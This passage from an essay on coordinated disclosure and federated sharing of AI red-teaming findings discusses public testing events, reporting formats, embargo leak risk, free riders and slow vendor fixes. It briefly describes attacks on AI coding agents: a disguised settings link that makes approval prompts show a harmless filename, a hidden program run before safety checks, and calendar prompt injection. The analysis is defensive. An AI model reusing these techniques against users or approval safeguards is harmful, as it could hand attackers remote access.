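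A student at DEF CON told Singh and colleagues that the event might help to make AI development fairer, but worried that companies were "just harvesting data". Even consultants hired as testers rarely learned what the companies did with their findings. Singh and colleagues found interviewees through their own networks and through other interviewees, so the interviews cannot show how common these complaints are.

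An organiser of one public event said that most people don't want to be involved in the details of AI design and "just want to be protected". That may well be true, but people can still want a say in what they need protection from. The events taught participants how models fail, although someone at the Tulsa event thought it was too advanced for beginners.

On this evidence, members of the public have mostly supplied labour and received some education. To act as auditors, they would need to choose some of the questions and get answers from vendors. For example, before testing the calendar connector, the coordinator could ask people who share a calendar with a carer or a former partner what could go wrong. It could pay them, turn some of their concerns into tests and publish the vendors' replies. This would take little time and would probably reveal situations that security professionals had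 not considered.

### Whether sharing findings would help

The case for federation holds only if the same flaws appear in several vendors' products, organisations can compare their records, and sharing leads to faster repairs.

There is good evidence that the same flaws recur across products, at least in coding agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes a flaw that the security company Wiz found in products including Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. A malicious project contains what looks like an ordinary settings file but is a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, such as the one that lists who may log in. When the agent asked for approval to edit the file, several of the products showed only the harmless name. A developer who approved the edit could unknowingly give an attacker remote access.

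Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports another flaw, which let seven coding agents run a malicious program hidden in a project before any safety check. Shared foundations explain some of these cases. SC Media's *Dozens of AI coding tool vulnerabilities discovered* covers more than 30 flaws in tools whose makers had overlooked dangers in the software they were built on. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that the three vendors shipped similar default configurations. The prize competitions also showed that attacks on one model often work on others.

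Flaws probably recur across products less often than these cases suggest, because a flaw in six products gets more attention than a flaw in one. A login error in one vendor's own servers would rarely concern its rivals. A federation should therefore focus on shared connectors, similar designs and attacks that transfer between models.

Comparing records is harder. Longpre and colleagues found that reporting forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields and used different categories of harm. Most identified the model only by name, although developers also need its version and how the tester accessed it. MITRE ATLAS helps with part of this problem by giving testers a shared name for each attack method. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as a catalogue of techniques for attacking data, models and agents.

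Existing records also leave out information that matters for agents. Cullen, who also wrote the note on the two jailbreaks, warns in a machine-readable record for CERT/CC that these records mainly list vendors rather than products and allow only "affected" or "not affected". In the calendar example, Cedar's customers could not learn from either label that the assistant had received the mislabelled text but resisted the attack 40 times. A useful record would include the number of attempts, the connector's version and the agent's permissions.

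A common format would not settle disagreements over what counts as a flaw. Anthropic said GhostApproval was outside its threat model, because a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the same behaviour as a vulnerability. A shared record should include both positions so that customers can decide which to accept.

The evidence that sharing speeds up repairs is the weakest, because a vendor can receive a warning and do nothing for months. Wiz told all six vendors about GhostApproval in early 2026. By July, three had fixed it, Anthropic had disputed it, and Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the report but said nothing further. Another flaw affected seven agents, of which three were patched before the findings became public and four were still vulnerable.

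Still, vendors cannot start repairing a flaw until they know about it. If only Alder had received the calendar report, the connector fix might have revealed the weakness to attackers before Birch and Cedar had installed it. Notifying all vendors at once reduces that risk. Sharing probably helps vendors start sooner, but something else, such as a publication date or pressure from customers, has to make them finish.

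### Leaks, free riders and slow vendors

Sharing a working attack with more organisations makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has an independent 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five organisations and 45% with thirty. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of flaws would attract criminals. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports itself, but the organisations that receive them must still protect them.

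Tiered access is better than keeping the finding secret from everyone. The connector's developer and the three vendors need the exact invitation, but other members need only the component's name and advice on how to limit it. Customers could receive the same advice early if it would not reveal the attack.

Free riding could slowly ruin a federation. Alder might spend heavily on outside testers while Birch spends nothing and still receives the findings. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that coordinated disclosure works only if organisations both share vulnerabilities and fix them, and that AI red teams often have no formal way to hold each other accountable. The federation could reserve its full library of tests for members that contribute money, testers or findings. But it should still warn Birch about vulnerabilities in Birch's own product, because withholding the warning would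 harm Birch's customers. Small companies, such as the connector's developer, should pay little and be able to exchange reports by email. Otherwise the federation would favour large vendors that can afford to process machine-readable reports.

Competition law is another concern because the members are rivals. A discussion of a technical flaw could turn into one about prices or launch dates, and an agreement to delay repairs would harm customers. The coordinator can reduce this risk by handling communication between members and removing product plans from the records. For the same reason, every company should stay free to repair its product during the embargo. If an early repair makes the flaw obvious, the coordinator can bring publication forward.

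Vendors may also worry about liability, since a dated notice could help a customer sue a company that ignored it. Their lawyers may therefore oppose joining, although the same risk is a reason to act on warnings. Coordinators can make mistakes too. CERT/CC's note lists DeepSeek among the services affected by the first jailbreak, but DeepSeek's own entry is marked "Not Affected". Vendors should be able to add a reply and get errors corrected quickly, but not block publication. Testers also need protection. In the example, Alder's safe harbour does not cover attacks on Birch, so the coordinator asks people who already have permission to test Birch and Cedar.

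Coordination also gets slower as more vendors join. If each vendor independently has a 90% chance of finishing its repair by the deadline, there is a 73% chance that three vendors will all be ready, but only a 35% chance that ten will. Waiting for everyone would leave all customers uninformed until the slowest vendor finished. The coordinator should therefore set the publication date when it sends the first notice, and grant one short extension only to a vendor that can show its repair is under way.
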